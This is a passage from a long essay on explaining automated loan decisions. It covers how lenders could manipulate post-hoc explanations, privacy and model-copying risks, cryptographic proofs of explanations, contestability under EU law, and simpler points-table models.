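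A lender could also use the language model to read the application but not to judge it. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a short program and ordinary software works out the answer. The small lender's version would extract I = 3, M = 1 and Y = 3 from the applicant's paragraph and put them into the original formula, which gives 5. She could check the three numbers for misreadings, and the rest of the procedure would be known exactly. However, the lender would have to ignore everything else she wrote, and it may have chosen a language model in order to use that information.

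## Can an explanation be checked without exposing the model?

Outsiders can check some explanations without seeing the model, but an applicant who has only her own letter usually can't. She needs other people's results, an inspector with access to the system, or a cryptographic proof from the lender.

The organisation that owes the explanation also writes it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the parties want different things. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender, which gives the lender a reason to send whichever explanation is hardest to challenge.

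Suppose a dishonest lender uses the small lender's network but adds one point for men. The first applicant (I = 3, M = 1, Y = 3) is a woman, so she still scores 5 and the lender refuses her. A man with the same record would score 6 and get the loan. The lender writes that another €500 a month would have got her approved, which is true, since 2·(3.5 − 1) + 1 = 6. It could also truthfully write that a fourth year at her address, or no missed payment, would have been enough. An honest lender that ignored gender would send her the same letter.

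The lender could also invent a rule. "We refuse anyone who earns less than €3,500", "we refuse anyone with a missed payment" and "we refuse anyone with less than four years at their address" all fit the applicant's refusal. They are false, because the network approves a woman who earns €3,000, has no missed payments and has just moved in, and another who earns €4,000 and has missed one payment. The applicant would have to know about these women to catch the lie.

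### Comparing answers

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that nobody can verify a single explanation from a remote service on its own. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and gives a different reason. They treat an explanation as a rule, such as "people in white shoes don't get in". Someone the bouncer turns away can confirm that she is wearing white shoes and was refused entry, but not that everyone in white shoes is refused. A service can therefore use a forbidden feature to make a decision, then explain a different model that ignores the feature but gives the same decision for this person. With two possible decisions, exactly half of all models that ignore the feature will give that same decision.

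Comparing two people's decisions can expose the lie. If two people match on every permitted feature but get different decisions, the service must have used a forbidden one. Le Merrer and Trédan call them an incoherent pair, and prove that a model has at least one such pair if and only if it relies on forbidden features. The applicant and the man with her record are an incoherent pair for the dishonest lender.

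Finding a pair with different results takes luck or many attempts. Among the 32 whole-number cases used earlier, the extra point for men changes the result only in the three that score exactly 5. A tester who picked cases at random and submitted each one twice, once as a man and once as a woman, would need 47 attempts for a 99% chance of finding one of those three.

Checking can take many more queries on real data. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit data and swapped four features between applicants: employment, sex and personal status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases on average, and swapping only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27%. They put the number of pairs needed for 99% confidence at 160 and 2,555 respectively, though the average rates alone would suggest roughly 106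 and 1,700. A lender could block anyone who sent that many queries, and a tester who submitted invented loan applications might well get into legal trouble.

A consumer group could instead collect letters from real applicants, but *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) suggests that this would probably achieve little. A local explanation describes the model's behavior in a small region around one person. An auditor can test that description only with other people in that region, and when a model has many features there are hardly any. The paper concludes that in typical high-dimensional settings, an auditor who sees only decisions and their local explanations can't check whether the explanations are accurate.

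### Hiding a feature from the explanation

An auditor who can query the system might run LIME or SHAP herself. This isn't safe either, because both methods query altered copies of a record, and many of the copies look unlike any real applicant. A system can behave one way on realistic records and another way on the copies. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built systems that decided purely by race or gender and tested whether a harmless decoy feature could take the blame. The table shows how often the protected feature lost first place in the explanation:

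| Data | LIME | SHAP | Decisions left unchanged in the SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| American defendants (race) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| American communities (race) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants (gender) | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The LIME versions left every decision unchanged. SHAP was harder to fool. With two decoys, the protected feature lost first place in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. An auditor benefits from keeping her method secret, since systems built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Testing real records would be better still, because the system can't treat them differently without changing its real decisions.

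Surrogates can also hide a feature's influence. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) started with a model that used American census data to predict high income, and whose rate of high-income predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They then searched for short rule lists that imitated the model but looked fairer. The best one agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points, so disagreeing in about 9% of cases was enough to remove more than half of the gap. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the model but the least important in the rule list. The small decision tree extracted from the lender's network had about the same fidelity, 91%, so a lender that reports such a figure has not ruled out that its surrogate is misleading.

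It was even easier to satisfy people one at a time. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women with unfavourable predictions and a noticeable gender gap among the people most like them. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave her actual result and showed no gender gap. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites a later proof that such deception remains possible even when the predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

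Researchers are working on ways to detect manipulation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats Slack's attack to test whether measures of explanation quality give manipulated explanations worse scores than correct ones, as a good measure should. But the paper compares average scores over a set of explanations, and an applicant has only one.

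### Choosing among true explanations

A lender that writes its own letters doesn't need these tricks, because it can choose from many true explanations. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A lender has similar freedom with attributions. In one test, two models made the same prediction 94% of the time, but even then their SHAP explanations could be quite different. In another, the SHAP explanations of a cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

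Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanations can't achieve the law's aims when the parties' interests conflict. To check an explanation, an examiner must at least be able to query the model, and they argue that once she can do that, she should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for someone looking for discrimination, but it is less convincing for an applicant who wants a loan next year, because she can use a true counterfactual whatever the lender's motive for choosing it.

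One could let the lender choose the explanation but require it to follow a fixed rule. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as giving an explanation that the provider's own procedure does not rank first. But a provider can look at the candidates and then announce a procedure that suits it. In the paper's loan example, ranking by the number of changed features favours a counterfactual that changes the applicant's gender, while ranking by distance on rescaled features favours one that does not. Both criteria are standard, so neither looks suspicious.

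Hinns and colleagues also tested whether auditors could detect cherry-picking statistically. Even with full access to the procedure, detection was extremely limited, because cherry-picking often changed how close, plausible or short the counterfactuals were by less than the ordinary variation between them. They therefore put more faith in standardised, reproducible procedures than in detecting cherry-picking afterwards.

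### Copying the model

One reason for lenders to say little is that a rival might use explanations to copy the model, which takes almost no effort if the model is very small. Suppose the small lender's letters gave the score and its slope for each feature. The first applicant's slopes are 2, −4 and 1. A customer with €4,000, one missed payment and one year at her address has slopes of 2, −2 and 0, and a customer with €1,000, two missed payments and six years has slopes of 0, −2 and 1. These two customers' slopes add up to the applicant's. A rival who knows that the network has two hidden units can infer that a different unit is switched on for each customer, and can then write down the whole formula from the three letters.

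For larger models, the danger depends on the type of explanation. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that an attacker can use optimal counterfactuals to copy decision trees and groups of trees efficiently. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that recovers such models exactly. However, it only works if the service returns the nearest counterfactual within limits that the attacker sets, and real services rarely do this.

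Attributions seem to reveal much less. Magara and colleagues tested the parts of an existing copying attack separately on six datasets and five types of model. Knowing which features ranked highest gave the copier no systematic advantage over picking features at random. But LIME explanations also sort continuous features such as income into bands by default, and knowing the edges of those bands raised the copy's fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. LIME places the edges at the quartiles of its background data, so they contain no information about the model, and a copier with similar data can work them out without the explanation. An improved attack that used no explanations beat the original by 16.3 points when the service withheld the edges, and by 7 points when it supplied them.

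This evidence only partly supports Edwards and Veale, who suggested that explanations obtained by querying a model could protect the secrets inside it. Such explanations may reveal little beyond what the model's answers already reveal. But someone can make a good copy from the answers alone, at least of the fairly simple models Magara and colleagues tested, if they have some similar data, know the type of model and see its estimated probabilities. The open exploration tools that Edwards and Veale favour therefore pose a greater risk than a letter to each refused applicant. A lender could reduce that risk by limiting the number of queries and showing only the decision, but these limits would also apply to honest testers.

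### Revealing who was in the training data

Explanations can also expose former customers. In a membership inference attack, somebody who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the developers trained the model on it. An attacker who succeeds would learn that the person once borrowed from this lender or, with a medical model, was a patient at a certain hospital.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether an attacker could use a model's explanations to tell which records it was trained on. Half the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so a small slope in the model's output at a record suggests that the record was used in training. The attack based on this worked on shopping and hospital-stay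 data with hundreds or thousands of features, where the models had partly memorised their training records. No version of the attack beat guessing on American census data or records of diabetic patients, which have far fewer features. LIME explanations gave the attacker no advantage in any experiment.

Case-based explanations are much riskier because they show real training records. Shokri and colleagues trained simple models on 2,000 records and explained each prediction with the five training records that had influenced it most. When they submitted a training record, the explanation included that same record 21% of the time for the census data and 63% of the time for the diabetic patients. For patients under ten, who made up 0.2% of the data, this happened every time. People with unusual records therefore risk exposure as well as the poorer explanations described earlier. An attacker could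 recover a significant part of the training set by submitting each revealed record as the next query.

Hiding the model behind a surrogate may not help. *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, cites evidence that a surrogate of the whole model can reveal more about whose records were in the training data than the model itself does. *DeepLeak* (2026) lists other attacks, including some that reconstruct a person's private data from her Shapley values. This matters little when the lender sends the values only to her, since she knows her own data, but it is a good reason not to publish them. Developers can use differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise to limit what any one record reveals, although too much noise would make the explanation less accurate.

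### Gaming

Lenders also worry that applicants will use explanations to raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. Edwards and Veale thought this fear overstated. They are probably right about much of the small lender's model, because someone who earns more and pays on time is usually a better risk. Time at an address is easier to game, since an applicant can keep using her parents' address after she has moved out.

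In the simulation by König and colleagues, advice stopped working after many people had followed it, so the problem should not be dismissed. The lender's case for secrecy is strongest for features that are easy to change and have little to do with repayment, but applicants also have the most reason to question those features.

### Inspection and audit

A court or data protection authority can examine a model without making it public, for example when a controller claims a trade secret. An official who read the dishonest lender's formula would spot the extra point for men at once. With a large network, she would have to switch the gender on applications, run them through the system, and count how many decisions changed. An independent auditor with permission to query the model could run the same test, preferably on records she chose herself.

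Bordt and colleagues expect such tests to be powerful if the examiner also has the source code and training data, but doubt she will have the resources to use them. Full access would let her confirm that the lender ran SHAP properly, but it would not settle whether SHAP and the lender's reference group were the right choices.

She also has to know that she is looking at the model the lender uses to make decisions. A lender could show her one model and use another, or change the model after she leaves. Keeping a dated copy of every model and a log of its decisions would help, but an applicant would still have to trust the lender's records.

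### Proving an explanation without showing the model

Cryptography can remove some of that need for trust. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe a system that works in two stages:

1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender can't later find different weights that match it.
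2. With each decision, the lender sends an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Here the statement is that the committed weights, run through an agreed version of LIME, produce this explanation of the decision.

LIME picks its altered records at random, so a lender could keep drawing until it got a convenient explanation. ExpProof prevents this by having the lender and the applicant each contribute a secret number, from which a fixed procedure generates the records. To save computation, the proof shows that the linear formula the lender found is very close to the best possible, rather than repeating the search for the best fit.

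Yadav and colleagues tested the system on two credit datasets and one census dataset, with 14 to 23 features. Their neural networks were very small, with two layers of 16 hidden units, and each explanation used 300 altered records. On a server with 64 processors, making a proof took at most about 90 seconds. Each proof was 13 kilobytes and took 0.12 seconds to check. Converting the weights into a form that the proof software could handle reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

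Ordinary LIME would be useless to the second applicant, whose score stays at 0 whatever small change he makes. Yadav and colleagues also tested a version that first looks for a nearby record with the opposite decision and explains the model there. Generating a proof for this version's explanation took almost five minutes and checking it took 0.3 seconds, which is still practical for a loan decision. These times are a poor guide to language models, which are vastly larger.

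A proof about a counterfactual might well be cheaper, since it needs only two runs of the model instead of 300. The lender could prove that its committed model refuses the first applicant's record and approves the same record with €500 more. It could also prove that changing her gender would make no difference. The dishonest lender could not do this, because its model gives the man 6. (To prove that no smaller change would have been enough, a lender would have to cover many more records.)

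ExpProof guarantees that the lender ran the agreed method on the committed model, but not that the method produced a good explanation. The proof will be valid even if LIME's straight line fits the model badly around the applicant. ExpProof also doesn't stop a lender from training a model to discriminate while producing harmless-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues note that ruling this out would require a separate proof of how the lender trained the model. Finally, the proof doesn't check whether the applicant's record is accurate, so the lender can still prove that its model refuses that record even if the missed payment belongs to somebody else.

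## Do explanations help people understand and contest decisions?

An explanation helps a person contest a decision if it shows her the data used to make the decision or lets her test a suspicion about it. Advice on how to get a better result next time is much less useful for this, and may make her more willing to accept a mistaken refusal. So far, experiments have more often measured whether people find explanations fair or useful than whether explanations help them notice that a decision is wrong.

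### What people make of an explanation

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tested four styles of explanation on members of the British public: attributions, counterfactuals, descriptions of a similar past customer, and statistics about people of the same age, gender or income. Participants read about fictional people who had received an unfavourable decision from a computer, for example about a loan or an insurance premium. They then rated statements such as "I understand the process by which the decision was made" on a five-point scale.

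The researchers ran three studies. In the first, 19 people each talked through 15 cases in a laboratory. In the second, 325 people online each saw 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. In the third, 65 people saw one person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which explained its decision in a different style.

The style of explanation made little difference to people who saw only one style. It had a barely significant effect on how fair the process seemed in the loan cases, and a clearer effect on whether the factors seemed appropriate. People who could compare styles had stronger opinions. They rated the explanation based on a similar past customer lowest, and consistently below the counterfactual. An applicant with one letter from one lender is more like the people in the second study, who saw only one style, though someone who applies to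 several lenders may be able to compare.

These ratings measure a feeling of understanding, which a false explanation could produce just as well. People who felt they understood a process also tended to call it fair (a correlation of 0.40), but either feeling could have led to the other. Binns and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a real model, and they did not set out to test how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic.

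The laboratory conversations suggest that an explanation could lead people to accept a wrong decision. One participant approved of a loan refusal because the explanation offered other options: "reject him, but give him alternatives". Suppose that the first applicant's missed payment is a recording error, and the lender tells her that another €500 a month would have been enough. People in the third study found this kind of explanation comparatively fair, so she might accept a refusal that the lender ought to reverse.

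Newer experiments also need careful reading because their tasks measure different things. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) measures preference by giving participants 32 loan scenarios and asking which of two pieces of feedback is more useful to the customer. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) similarly has laypeople evaluate explanations of loan and medical decisions. In *Trust in Transparency* (2025), participants play loan applicants who enter details such as age and income ten times and receive different types of explanation or none. Such a study can show what makes people trust a system, but more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

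*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) can measure whether people catch mistakes, because the AI's advice is sometimes wrong. After eight practice cases, participants approve or refuse eight loan requests, some with the help of examples, rules or counterfactuals. However, they play the loan officer, who has only the file, rather than the applicant, who knows whether the file is true. A more relevant experiment would give each participant a life history, put one false entry in the lender's record of it, and count how many people noticed the error with each type of explanation.

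### What counts as a wrong decision?

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contestation from recourse by what the person believes. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to change her circumstances, while someone contesting it thinks it was wrong and wants evidence. The paper defines "wrong" by comparing the actual decision with two better ones. For a loan application, let x be the applicant's true data and x̃ the data the lender holds. Let p(x) be the true chance that an applicant with data x repays, p̂ the model's estimate of that chance, and τ the lender's threshold.

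| Decision | Approve if |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | She would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ |

A loan refusal is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid. It is epistemically contestable if the applicant's true data justified approval at the lender's own threshold. A refusal can be normatively but not epistemically contestable, because some people with poor prospects do repay. Both definitions judge the lender by its own aims, so they exclude complaints that those aims are unjust.

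No applicant can prove directly that she would have repaid, and nobody knows the true chance p(x), so the practical question is how much evidence should be enough. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish a triggering standard, which is enough evidence to start a review, from an overturn standard, which is enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that would justify a reversal. This partly explains why the two groups differ in how much they expect from counterfactuals.

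Under the stricter standard, counterfactuals prove little. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant at €3,000 a month but would approve her at €3,500, and she thinks the difference is too small to decide a loan. If both records deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal.

LIME has a similar limit. Suppose it reported that a higher income lowers her score, and she is right that income should raise it. If LIME's straight line fits well enough, the model's estimate must be wrong somewhere near her record. But the error may affect somebody else, or be too small to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove both results, and a third for Anchors, a method that looks for a rule that determines the result for most similar records. Since most models make errors somewhere near most people, a lender has no reason to reverse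 a refusal on this evidence alone. A result as odd as scores falling when income rises might still be enough to trigger a review.

### A missed payment that never happened

A recording error is the clearest case in which information can overturn a decision. Suppose the first applicant has never missed a payment, and the lender has attached someone else's to her file. As before, the lender's record gives her a score of 5, and the true one would give 9. Whether she discovers this depends on what the lender sends her:

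| What the lender sends | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|
| "Another €500 a month would have been enough." | No |
| "Another year at your address would have been enough." | No |
| "You would have been approved with no missed payment." | Yes, because she knows she has none |
| Shapley values against the €2,000 customer: income +2, missed payment 0, address −3 | Probably not, because the missed payment appears to have no effect |
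| "We used an income of €3,000, one missed payment and three years at your address." | Yes |

The first two statements are true of the model, but she could not learn from them that it had used a missed payment. The last one does not explain the model, but it is the most dependable because it would reveal an error in any of the three entries.

Huang and Grote describe a similar case. A bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file for a woman they call Aisha, and refuses her a mortgage because of it. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error if it gave a limit she already met. But such errors are more or less random, so the bank can't know in advance which counterfactual would reveal one. They recommend that the bank confirm the record with her instead.

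Even the wording of a counterfactual can affect whether someone notices an error. Suppose the error is instead in the applicant's income, which is recorded as €3,000 a month when she really earns €3,600. If she were told she needed "another €500 a month", she would think she needed €4,100. She would see at once that something was wrong if she were told she needed "an income of €3,500 instead of €3,000".

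Finding an error does not always overturn the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues require a person to prove the correct values and show that they change the model's result. They would therefore give people "what-if" access, which lets them query the model a limited number of times with altered data. The first applicant could enter zero missed payments and see her score rise to 9. The lender would find it hard to object without doubting its own model. If one of the second applicant's three missed payments were false, however, his score would rise only from 0 to 1. He could have the entry corrected, but the lender would still refuse him.

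European law covers this type of mistake fairly well, because people can get a copy of their data and must be able to tell which data the controller used. The data are harder to check if there are thousands of entries, or if the entries are traces of behaviour, which the applicant can't compare with a bank statement.

### When the data are right

A decision based on correct data can still be unlawful. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose poor results in personality tests counted against him. He needed the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview. That alone would not have been enough, because he also had to connect his result with his illness and show that the illness did not affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to show that it did not.

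Methods that search for recourse tend to exclude the counterfactuals most useful for a discrimination claim, because nobody can change their race or age to get a loan. The dishonest lender, for example, gave the first applicant accurate advice but never told her that a man with her record would have got the loan. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to rely on that fact even if some distance measure ranks another change as smaller.

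A full check also has to cover combinations of characteristics. A model might refuse an applicant if only her race were different, or only her gender, but approve her if both were. With ten such characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

A different problem arises when a generally sound pattern does not fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, the prediction would be different" helps him only if he knows that the pattern depends on low iron and that his disorder tends to have the opposite effect.

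Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact "overruling evidence" because it lies outside the model's features and would change the result if somebody took it into account. For the applicant, it might be a letter from her bank admitting that a fault in its system caused the missed payment. In support, they prove that perfectly calibrated decisions based on more evidence produce no more mistakes, on average, than decisions based on less.

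That holds if the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, but it can fail for a cautious lender. Suppose 94 of 100 applicants would repay, and the lender approves only people whose chance of repaying is above 90%. It approves all 100 and makes six mistakes. A new fact then separates 50 people who will all repay from 50 of whom 44 will. The second group's chance of repaying is 88%, so the lender refuses all 50 and wrongly turns away 44. The lender still considers this a better result, because it treats a default as far worse than a lost customer. More evidence therefore does not protect applicants as a group from wrongful refusals. An individual with a favourable fact should still be able to submit it, and Article 22 gives her a right to express her point of view.

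The remaining type of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains ten and seven refuse an applicant. At least 30% of the models are wrong about her, because either the three that approve her or the seven that refuse her must be mistaken. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a measure of her chances of contesting the decision successfully, but it doesn't show which group is wrong, and the lender's own model may have been right to refuse her. The split looks like a good reason for a human to review the decision, but a weak reason to approve her automatically.

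They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to this information. That is doubtful in Germany, because the Bundesgerichtshof ruled in October 2026 that the right does not cover information about a score's informative value. The GDPR's text gives firmer support to their case for letting people see their data and add to it.

Both papers want people to be able to query the model. Huang and Grote would let the person choose the queries, so that the lender can't pick only harmless ones. But each query makes it easier to copy the model or extract private data, so the number has to be limited, and an applicant may waste the few she gets. They therefore suggest having case workers who know the law and the model help applicants. A case worker might have asked Behm about his medical history and told him to test the effect of his personality score. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025)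 likewise includes legal representatives among the people designers should write explanations for. This help costs money, which weakens the argument that counterfactuals are a cheap way to meet the duty to explain.

### Explanation or justification?

Górski doubts that people need a better technical explanation. He distinguishes the context of discovery, which is how a decision came about, from the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but she doesn't have to describe the brain activity that led to her decision. Polish judges may rely on an expert, but they can't justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided. In Górski's view, a bank that relies on a credit score should not be able to justify its decision merely by citing the score.

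To justify its decision, the small lender might say that it lends only where repayment is likely, that its file shows a missed payment, and that past customers with similar records repaid less often. The applicant could then deny missing the payment, ask for the evidence about past customers, or argue that those customers were not really like her. A list such as "−2, −4, −1" gives her much less to dispute. Górski adds that lawyers shown the output of explanation tools, such as text with the influential passages highlighted, were unsure what to make of it.

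*Justifiability and AI* (2026) goes further and concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. The paper distinguishes motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in its favour. It argues that effective explanations require motivating reasons, while effective justifications require only normative ones. The conclusion is plausible for a medical test that has proved reliable in trials, since a patient may not care how the test works.

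It is less convincing when a refusal may be discriminatory. The lender that favours men could give the first applicant an excellent justification based on her income and missed payment, and every sentence could be true. The refusal would still be unlawful if a man with the same record got the loan. To show this, she needs to know what affected the decision, which a good justification can hide. European law also requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", which a justification alone does not give.

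The case for explanation is strongest when people contest decisions, because an explanation can expose wrong inputs and forbidden grounds. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which consulted experts about the GDPR, treats understanding how the model works and why it reached a decision as a precondition for contesting that decision. It adds that people may also want to verify decisions in their favour. This matters in the case of the dishonest lender, because the man it approved has half of the evidence against it.

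Explanations and justifications can go together. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, propose principles for designing justifications as part of explainable AI. The balance between the two may also depend on the area of law, and Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How should AI decisions be explained?*, point out that the AI Act has received far more discussion than other areas. When a lender refuses credit, it should first state which facts it used and how they affected the result, then defend its use of them. If it writes the defence first, it may be tempted to choose the facts that are easiest to defend.

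### The transparency fallacy

All of this assumes that people ask for an explanation, receive a useful one and have the energy to act on it. Edwards and Veale warned in 2018 of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information creates the illusion of a remedy. They compared it with consent to privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads and nobody can negotiate. Consent has become a formality that protects companies instead of the people it was meant to protect. Similarly, a bank could send thousands of explanations and report that it had complied, but keep making the same mistakes.

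Edwards and Veale had no figures on how often people use the right, but the court cases described earlier show how slowly it can work. The applicant whom TeamBank refused waited more than seven years for a court to order a better explanation of the score, and the order did not get them the loan. CK's dispute over a €10 contract produced a judgment that helps other people throughout the EU, but it took unusual persistence. Controllers could provide better evidence by publishing how many explanations people request, how many decisions they then contest, and how many of those the controller reverses.

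Impact assessments come earliest among the alternatives that Edwards and Veale recommend. The GDPR requires a controller to assess high-risk processing before it starts. Under the draft guidance they describe, processing needed an assessment if it met two of the listed risk factors. Credit scoring meets at least two, because it scores individuals and can lead to automated decisions with significant effects. An assessment of the small lender could check how often it confuses customers with similar names, and require it to have every applicant confirm her data before the model runs. That would prevent errors that an explanation can only reveal afterwards. But controllers carry out these assessments themselves and don't have to publish them, so an outsider may not know whether anyone asked the right questions.

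The GDPR encourages voluntary certification seals for controllers, but these look weaker because a certifier funded by its members' fees has little reason to punish those members. Edwards and Veale cite TrustE, a privacy seal whose operator had a history of overlooking serious breaches by American companies or punishing them lightly.

Collective action worked better, at least in the Uber case. The French drivers' complaints led to an investigation of the whole system, and Uber stopped the practices, although its appeal against the fine is still open. An explanation given to one driver would have covered only his own account. A large set of cases can also show a pattern of discrimination that no single case reveals. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise an organisation to complain for them. It also lets member states decide whether organisations may act without any individual's request,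 which matters more for people who don't know that software made the decision.

Such organisations would need access to models and data, which courts have been reluctant to order. Edwards and Veale suggest secure depositories, modelled on the rooms where statistical offices let researchers analyse confidential records. These audits are better than individual letters at finding a hidden point for men or a high error rate for one group. They are much worse at finding the error in the first applicant's case, because the auditor cannot know that she paid on time.

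## Would a simpler model remove the difficulty?

A simpler model makes it much easier to explain how somebody got a score, but it doesn't explain why the score depends on those facts or why each one counts as much as it does. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for simpler models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly, instead of building black boxes (models whose workings people cannot follow) and explaining them afterwards.

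Part of her argument is that any explanation simpler than the black box is wrong somewhere, like the surrogates described earlier, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong about their case. Another part concerns mistakes in the data. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend, can use more than 100 facts about a person. If a clerk types one of them wrongly, the score may change without anybody noticing, whereas a defendant could check a score from a short formula by redoing the sum.

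Rudin also denies that people usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. When many different models fit the same records almost equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises her proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate. According to the same paper, this rule would be likely to keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions. It probably would, but partly because the proof is so hard to give. A lender that fails to find a good readable model has not shown that none exists. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, which a regulator could enforce much more easily. An organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

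### How to build a points table

One kind of readable model is a rule list, a short series of conditions that the user checks in order. One of Rudin's examples predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. It is about as accurate as COMPAS. Its use of sex is also visible in the rules, so a defendant who objects to that can find it without an expert.

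An additive model calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f can be a curve, which a reader can study on its own because the other features don't affect it. A points table, which lenders call a scorecard, is an additive model whose curves are steps with whole-number heights. Developers typically build one like this:

1. Divide each feature into bands, such as "no missed payment" and "at least one".
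2. Compare how former customers in each band behaved. Suppose that 720 of the 760 customers with no missed payment repaid and 40 did not, which is 18 to 1. Of the 240 with a missed payment, 180 repaid and 60 did not, which is 3 to 1.
3. Choose how many points should stand for a doubling of these odds, say 20. The first band's odds are six times better, so it deserves 20 · log₂(6), or about 52 points more.
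4. Fit the points for all features together. People who miss payments may also move house more often, and separate calculations would count the same risk twice.
5. Round the points, and add a constant to each feature so that none are negative.

The small lender could replace its network with the plain formula 2I − 4M + Y from the earlier sections. If it adds 4 to every score and raises its threshold from 6 to 10, the formula turns into this table for the 32 whole-number cases:

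| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Monthly income of €1,000, €2,000, €3,000 or €4,000 | 2, 4, 6 or 8 |
| No missed payment, or one | 4 or 0 |
| One, two, three or four years at the address | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |

The first applicant gets 6 + 0 + 3 = 9 points and needs 10. She can see how many points each fact contributed and how many another year would add, and both figures apply to every other applicant too. The table and the network give different results in only one of the 32 cases, so the lender would lose very little by using the table.

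Bands make the table less precise than the formula behind it. If the lender counts every income from €3,000 to just under €4,000 as €3,000, a raise of €500 no longer helps the applicant, although the formula would have given her the missing point. A table can also become too long to be readable. With several hundred rows, she could still check the addition but would struggle to work out which changes were worth making.

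### What readability costs in accuracy

On data that comes as a table of meaningful features, the cost is often close to zero. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 such datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Microsoft's InterpretML project, which develops one of these additive models, published the following results for predicting high incomes from American census data. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

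| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Additive model with a curve for each feature | 0.928 |
| Boosted trees | 0.927 |
| Logistic regression (a straight line for each feature) | 0.907 |
| Random forest | 0.903 |

The additive model matched the boosted trees here, while the straight-line model scored about two hundredths lower. A points table can follow a curve in steps, so it may lose less than a straight line does. Even a small loss can matter to a bank. If a readable model judged 89% of 10,000 applicants correctly and a black box judged 90% correctly, the readable model would make 100 more mistakes. Some of those mistakes would be refusals of people who would have repaid, and those people might reasonably prefer the black box.

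The more serious objection is that many tasks don't start from meaningful features. A single pixel of a scan means nothing, so a table that awarded points for each pixel would be useless to a patient. The same is true of recordings and, to a lesser extent, of free text. Rudin accepts that images need different methods, and gives examples of networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of known pictures. A person can follow that comparison, although how the network measures similarity is still hard to understand. Most lenders can't rely on this objection, because their data already consist of meaningful features such as incomes and payment records.

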